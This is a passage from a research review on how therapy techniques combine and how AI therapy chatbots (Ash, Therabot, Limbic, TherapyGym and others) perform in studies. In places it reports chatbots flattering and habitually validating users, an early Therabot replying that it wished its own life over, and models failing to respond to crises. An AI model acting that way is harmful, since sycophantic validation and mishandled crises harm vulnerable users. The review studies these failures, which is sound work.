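The MATCH trials provide almost no direct evidence about panic, since only one of the 174 children in the first trial had panic disorder. But the anxiety manual behind MATCH combines relaxation with gradual exposure, much as some panic treatments combine slow breathing with exercises that bring on the feared sensations. The manual teaches both in a set order, so a child can learn to relax without using relaxation to escape the exposure.

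To find out whether the two techniques help or hinder each other, researchers could assign patients to exposure, breathing training, both or neither. Let each μ be the average improvement in one group. The interaction is

(μ_both − μ_breathing) − (μ_exposure − μ_neither)

The first bracket is the benefit of exposure for patients who also learn slow breathing, and the second is its benefit for those who don't. A negative result would mean that breathing training makes exposure less effective.

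Interactions are hard to detect. Suppose N patients are split equally among the four groups and individual results have a standard deviation of σ. The average benefit of exposure has a standard error of 2σ/√N, because the researchers compare two halves of the sample. The interaction has a standard error of 4σ/√N, because it combines the averages of four smaller groups. For an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of 0.5 standard deviations, the trial needs about 125 patients. It needs about 500 to detect an interaction of that size and about 2,000 for an interaction half that size.

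This helps explain why even Pompoli and colleagues' pooled analysis couldn't settle whether breathing retraining undermines exposure. Its roughly 4,000 participants, who would have been plenty for one trial of this kind, were spread across studies of many different packages, and few comparisons isolated these two techniques.

Their result still supports cautious planning. A developer who can't tell whether two techniques conflict could include the one with better evidence and add the other only for patients with a specific reason to use it. Craske and Barlow use slow breathing in much this way.

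### Why an unplanned mixture needs a different test

Every therapist in these trials, including those in usual care, was deciding what to do for a particular patient. No trial had a group in which the next technique was chosen at random. MATCH had an advantage in two trials and none in New Zealand, so neither result shows that a stepwise mixture would work or that planning is unnecessary.

A model trained on transcripts from MATCH therapists could learn when to change treatments as well as how to deliver them. Pooled transcripts from therapists who each followed a single manual would contain no examples of such changes, so a model trained on them could learn only how to deliver each treatment.

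Researchers could test this directly by giving three groups of patients the same techniques in the same amounts. In the first group, therapists would follow a selection rule. Each patient in the second group would get the exact treatment plan the rule had produced for someone in the first group, regardless of how their own symptoms changed. In the third group, the researchers would shuffle the order of the techniques.

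If the first group did better than the second, the benefit would come from responding to the individual patient. If the second did better than the third, it would come from the order of the techniques, which is closer to what the plan test measures. Shuffling real treatment would be hard to justify for seriously ill patients, so the trial might have to start with mild problems and stop when a patient got worse.

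## What do AI systems that offer therapy do?

General-purpose language models that act as therapists tend to sympathise, reassure and ask questions, but carry out little of any treatment. Further training or instructions can move them towards a recognisable method, usually CBT. People have improved while using some therapy chatbots, but no published trial appears to have compared a model trained on several schools of therapy with the same model trained on one.

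### Where each system gets its method

General models such as ChatGPT learned from collections of text that nobody assembled to teach therapy. Their developers did not choose a school of therapy, so any method the models use has to come from that text, from later training or from the user's request.

Ash, an app made by Slingshot AI, is the clearest case of a product trained on pooled demonstrations. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* that the developers first trained a model on mental health data, including more than 100,000 hours of anonymised transcripts, then fine-tuned it with clinicians' annotations. The data covered psychodynamic therapy, CBT, motivational interviewing and two therapies derived from CBT, dialectical behaviour therapy and acceptance and commitment therapy. The developers wanted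 a range of approaches so that Ash could adapt to each user's preferences.

Slingshot AI promises in its launch announcement that Ash will deliver "the right modality at the right time". To do this, Ash would need something like MATCH's flowchart for deciding when to change treatments. Ash could have learned such a rule from therapists who switched methods in response to their patients, or from the clinicians' annotations. Hull and colleagues don't describe a rule. They measured users' symptoms, social lives and relationship with the app, but not which school of therapy Ash was following.

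Research models also combine material from different schools of therapy. *coTherapist* (2026), a model meant to support clinicians, draws on therapy manuals, textbooks and 552 lecture transcripts from several families of therapy. Most of this material explains how to do therapy rather than recording anyone doing it. *Graph2Counsel* (2026) uses artificial counselling dialogues instead. It lists offering an alternative perspective as a technique of CBT, narrative therapy and compassion-focused therapy, which shows why demonstrations are difficult to sort by school.

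Dartmouth College's Therabot learned from demonstrations of a single school of therapy, after two earlier versions failed. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) describes both failures. The researchers trained the first version on conversations from peer support websites. When they typed that they felt depressed, it replied that it wanted its own life to be over. They trained the second on transcripts of educational psychotherapy footage. It answered the same message with "Mm hmm, go on", and by the fifth message it had usually traced the user's problems to a parent.

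The second version's reply could be an example of majority choice. Suppose therapists say "Mm hmm, go on" in 5% of their replies, and no other reply makes up more than 1%. A model that always gives the most common reply would say "Mm hmm, go on" every time. The second version could also have failed because it was an early language model and wasn't very capable.

The team then spent three years writing its own scenarios and replies, with help from more than 100 people. According to Psychiatric News (2025), the resulting dialogues simulated CBT sessions. *DiaCBT* (2025) is a similar research dataset, with labels for 14 CBT techniques that experts selected.

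A developer can also leave a general model unchanged and add instructions or another component. The company Limbic has built what it calls a clinical reasoning layer, which works with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3.

### Do general models follow a recognisable method?

Most tests use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, on which raters score a session from 0 to 6 for each of 11 skills, such as setting an agenda or assigning homework. A low score shows that a session was not good CBT, but the session may still have followed another method, since good psychodynamic therapy could also score badly.

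In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small general model, in short conversations with simulated patients. They also tested a version they had trained to do CBT. Clinicians rated the conversations without knowing which version produced them. The table gives their scores, from 0 to 1, for the nine skills that raters could score reliably.

| Skill | Original model | After CBT training |
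|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Understanding | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Collaboration | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Pacing | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Asking for feedback | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Focus on key thoughts and behaviours | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Setting an agenda | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| Strategy for change | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Homework | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The original model scored highest on the skills closest to the common factors, but even those scores were low. It had almost no strategy for helping the patient change.

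In one pair of conversations, a simulated patient says that keeping a journal brings back their fear. The original model suggests breathing exercises to calm down. The trained model asks where in the body the patient feels the fear, and later proposes sitting silently with another person for five minutes to notice what comes up. The two replies differ much as the slow-breathing therapist's and the exposure therapist's do.

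Larger general models did at least as well without the extra training. An automated judge scored OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.65 and Llama 4 Scout at 0.61, both using only a prompt, and the trained Qwen model at 0.59. A capable general model can therefore produce something that looks like CBT on request. All of these models are old as of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

#### Comparing models with therapists

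Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, used 17 CBT sessions that licensed therapists had role-played with actors for YouTube. For each therapist reply, they gave five small models the conversation up to that point and had each model write its own reply. GPT-4o then scored the models and the therapists on six skills.

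The therapists scored higher than every model on five of the six. On strategy, which includes following a consistent plan for change, the therapists scored 3.29 out of 6 and the models scored between 1.76 and 2.71. The exception was guided discovery, which means using questions to help clients reach their own conclusions. Two models scored 3.88 on this, and the therapists scored 3.41.

Some models asked questions almost all the time. On a scale from 0 to 2 for exploring the client's feelings, GPT-4o-mini scored 1.94 and Llama 3 scored 1.92, about twice the therapists' 0.91. Mistral and Qwen asked less but expressed sympathy far more than the therapists did. Each model seems to do habitually what therapists do only some of the time.

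Bedi and colleagues also tried giving the models relevant passages from CBT tutorials. This brought little improvement, and most skill scores fell. But the models given passages saw only the last three turns of the conversation, while the others saw all of it, so the loss of context may have outweighed any benefit from the passages.

This test provides little evidence of whether a model can keep to its own plan. A therapist had led the conversation before each reply, so the model only had to continue the therapist's treatment.

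#### Knowing CBT and doing it

*Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on a 220-question CBT exam, and they scored between 75% and 96%. Human experts then rated the models' replies to simulated patients. They gave the lowest ratings to DeepSeek-R1-8B, which had scored highest on the exam, and classed two-thirds of that model's replies as validation.

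For their main experiment, Sinha and colleagues had the other three models draft three replies at every turn. One draft validated and reflected the patient's feelings, one asked Socratic questions to help the patient examine a belief, and one offered an alternative perspective. The model then scored its drafts and sent the best. Each model held 14 conversations of ten turns and made these choices:

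| Model | Validation and reflection | Socratic questions | Alternative perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 64% | 26% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 | 21% | 78% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS | 82% | 18% | 0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that all three models remained biased towards validation. Gemma's choices don't fit that conclusion well, although reviewers often saw strong validation in its replies too. The researchers also ran the models at a low temperature, which would exaggerate any preference a model already had.

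They report that their guidance changed the models' behaviour by only 1.2% to 1.3%. That figure needs some care, because it isn't the share of replies that changed. It comes from the formula

F = w · Δ² / (d + ε)

where w is the weight of the chosen technique, Δ is how much the guidance changed the reply's distance from the patient's words, and d is how far the reply moved from the model's usual replies. The small constant ε allows for the wording of the prompt. Squaring Δ makes the result small even when a reply changes noticeably. If w is 0.8, Δ is 0.1 and d + ε is 0.6, F is 1.3%.

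It is also unclear how often the models should have responded differently. Eight reviewers with relevant backgrounds judged whether the model had sent the best of its three drafts, and their agreement was only slightly above chance.

*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study that found a similar pattern in live sessions. The chatbots showed a lot of empathy but did not consistently adapt CBT techniques to each user.

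### Why supportive replies are the default

A system that mixed schools at random would interpret the patient's relationship with the therapist in one reply, assign a thought record in another and suggest an exposure exercise in a third. The tests show little sign of this, though none of them covered techniques from schools other than CBT.

The models mostly produce remarks and questions that therapists from any school might use. These were also the most common interventions in the sessions that Tschuschke and colleagues analysed, so a model that made the majority choice across schools would favour them.

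The default doesn't amount to the common factors either. In Wampold's account, therapy also needs a believable explanation of the patient's distress and has to get the patient to do things that help. The original Qwen model offered some of the warmth of therapy but neither of these. It set no homework and had almost no strategy.

Preference training is another likely cause, because people who rate an assistant's replies may reward it for agreeing with them. Bedi and colleagues found that several models responded to clients with enthusiastic approval. GPT-4o-mini, for example, assured one client that their feelings and decisions should matter most. A CBT therapist would more often help the client examine the underlying belief. Bedi and colleagues connect this approval to how developers train models to be agreeable, but they did not compare models before and after preference training.

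The differences between models fit this explanation. Gemma mostly chose questions and GPT-OSS mostly chose validation, even though both had probably learned from much of the same public text. Therabot's second version suggests that preference training isn't the only cause, because The Star attributes its empty replies to therapy transcripts and mentions no training on people's preferences.

On balance, the default looks more like a habit than a blend of schools of therapy, and preference training probably strengthens it. Researchers could test this by giving the same simulated patients to a base model and its post-trained versions. Olmo 3, which Karouzos and colleagues used to study the loss of variety, would be suitable because versions from each stage of training are available.

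A model that validates the patient in every reply would be consistent, but it would have no plan for treating the patient's problem.

### Moving a model towards one method

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen with reinforcement learning, so it learned from scores instead of demonstrations. An automated judge gave each conversation d a reward of

R(d) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Cᵢ(d)/6 − Σⱼ λⱼ · Vⱼ(d)

Here Cᵢ is the score for skill i, and Vⱼ is 1 if the model committed safety violation j, such as failing to respond to a crisis, and 0 otherwise. The weights wᵢ and λⱼ set how much each skill and violation counts.

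The model held four conversations with each simulated patient, and the software compared their rewards. If the rewards were 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, their mean would be 0.35 and their standard deviation 0.15, so the standardised rewards would be −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training would then make everything the model had written in the last conversation more likely, and everything it had written in the other three less likely.

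This kind of training can encourage coherence because the reward covers the whole conversation. A model can earn a higher score by setting an agenda at the start and returning to it later. Ordinary preference training on single replies doesn't reward this. But the model gave only about five replies per conversation, so the training didn't test whether it could keep to a plan for several weeks.

In the clinicians' ratings, the average rate of safety violations also fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The automated judge found a violation rate of 0.43 without the safety penalty and 0.13 with it. A model can apparently get better at CBT techniques and still fail to handle a crisis.

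#### Limbic's reasoning layer

Limbic's researchers compared general models with and without an added method in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They randomly assigned 227 people to a live session with a general model, the same model with Limbic's layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the session.

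According to the company's summary, the models with the layer scored 43% higher on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale than the models alone. They also scored higher than the human therapists. The improvement was similar for GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, so it probably didn't depend on a quirk of one model.

A percentage is hard to interpret without the scores behind it. A 43% rise would take a model from 2 to 2.9 or from 3 to 4.3, and those are very different levels of skill. Limbic also has a commercial interest in the result, and although blind ratings protect against favouritism by the raters, the company still chose what to measure. A layer built to supply structured therapy should do well on a scale that rewards structured CBT. Human therapists' ratings on such scales predict their patients' recovery only weakly.

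#### One model prompted in four schools

Liu (2025), in *All Therapies Are Equal*, asked which school suits a language model best.

In the MIT thesis, GPT-4.1-mini acted as a CBT, narrative, psychodynamic or solution-focused therapist. Narrative therapy helps people retell the story of their problems, and solution-focused therapy has them describe what they want and build on what already works. Each therapist came in two versions, one of which reflected on the patient's state of mind before replying. The eight versions held 240 sessions with scripted AI patients, or 30 each if Liu divided them evenly.

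Liu measured the projected change on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Solution-focused therapy produced a projected improvement of about 4 points, significantly more than the other three schools. Immediate distress fell by a similar, modest amount in all four. The extra reflection made no difference to either measure.

The result suggests that a prompt naming a school can change what a general model does, so the model has not reduced the schools to a single blend. This is weak evidence about which school would help people, because the patients were AI systems. Both measures describe the patient, so they can't show how faithfully the model followed each school.

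### What happened to patients

The best-known trial is of Therabot, which VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes as the first generative mental health chatbot with clinical results in a published trial. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that the trial had 106 participants with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Symptoms fell by 51% among participants with depression who used Therabot, and users rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

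The comparison group was on a waiting list (Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*), so the trial tested Therabot against no treatment. John Torous, a psychiatrist who was not involved, told The New York Times (reprinted in The Star) that ChatGPT or even a game of Tetris might have had similar effects. Nick Jacobson, the study's senior author, defended the comparison on the grounds that most people with mental health conditions are not in treatment. That makes it a reasonable test of whether to offer Therabot, but it can't show whether the CBT demonstrations caused the benefit.

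Ash's results come from a study with no comparison group. Hull and colleagues followed 305 users who started with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Over six weeks, depression scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations and anxiety scores by 0.77, and the improvements lasted to week ten. At least one author is affiliated with Slingshot AI, which collected the data as part of its own quality checks.

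Some of this improvement would probably have happened without the app. People tend to download such an app when they feel unusually bad, and the study admitted only those with high scores. If the cutoff admitted the worse half of the people who answered an advertisement, and scores taken a few weeks apart had a correlation of 0.7, the admitted group's average would fall by 0.24 standard deviations of the whole group without any treatment. Scores vary less within the admitted group, so the same fall would be about 0.4 of that group's standard deviations, half of what Ash's users showed. The study also left out people who never completed a follow-up questionnaire, and they may have found the app less helpful.

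In slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, Slingshot AI describes Ash as a wellbeing app that is not a replacement for professional help, and the company doesn't present it as a treatment.

Limbic's researchers analysed conversations from 8,920 people who used the company's app, some of them alongside human therapy in Britain's National Health Service. Among those with the most exposure to the reasoning layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. The researchers did not assign exposure at random. The layer does more during structured therapy sessions than during open conversation, so people willing to work through a session got more of it. Those people might have recovered more often than the others even without the layer.

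*Generative AI-Enabled Therapy Support Tool Improves Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the company, also reports better outcomes in the health service. Patients used the tool to practise CBT between sessions with a human therapist, so the results apply to its use as a supplement to therapy.

Other results are less encouraging. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression over a year. Shroff (2026), in *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression*, reports the same lack of benefit. But an average over everyone given access can hide a benefit to regular users. If a chatbot improved regular users' symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations, but only a fifth of the mothers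 used it regularly and the rest did not benefit, the average improvement would be 0.06. A review that Yesil (2026) describes in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* found modest reductions in depression across trials, but the trials were too weak to show whether the technology was responsible.

#### The missing comparison

None of these studies shows whether pooling schools helps or harms patients. Ash learned from several schools and Therabot from one, but they also differ in their underlying models, the quality of their data and the people who used them. Ash's 0.80 can't be compared with Therabot's 51%, because the first is in standard deviations and the second is a percentage of the starting score. Therabot's third version improved on its second, but the team had also replaced transcripts of real speech with replies written for the purpose, so the improvement can't be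 attributed to the number of schools alone.

A fair test would train two copies of one base model on equal amounts of equally good data, one copy on data from a single school of therapy and the other on data from several. Researchers would then randomly assign patients to the copies and measure the patients' symptoms. They would also need to rate the transcripts, because a copy trained on several schools might still keep to one method with each patient.

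Such a trial would need about 700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, which is about CBT's average advantage over other therapies. That would make it more than six times as large as the Therabot trial.
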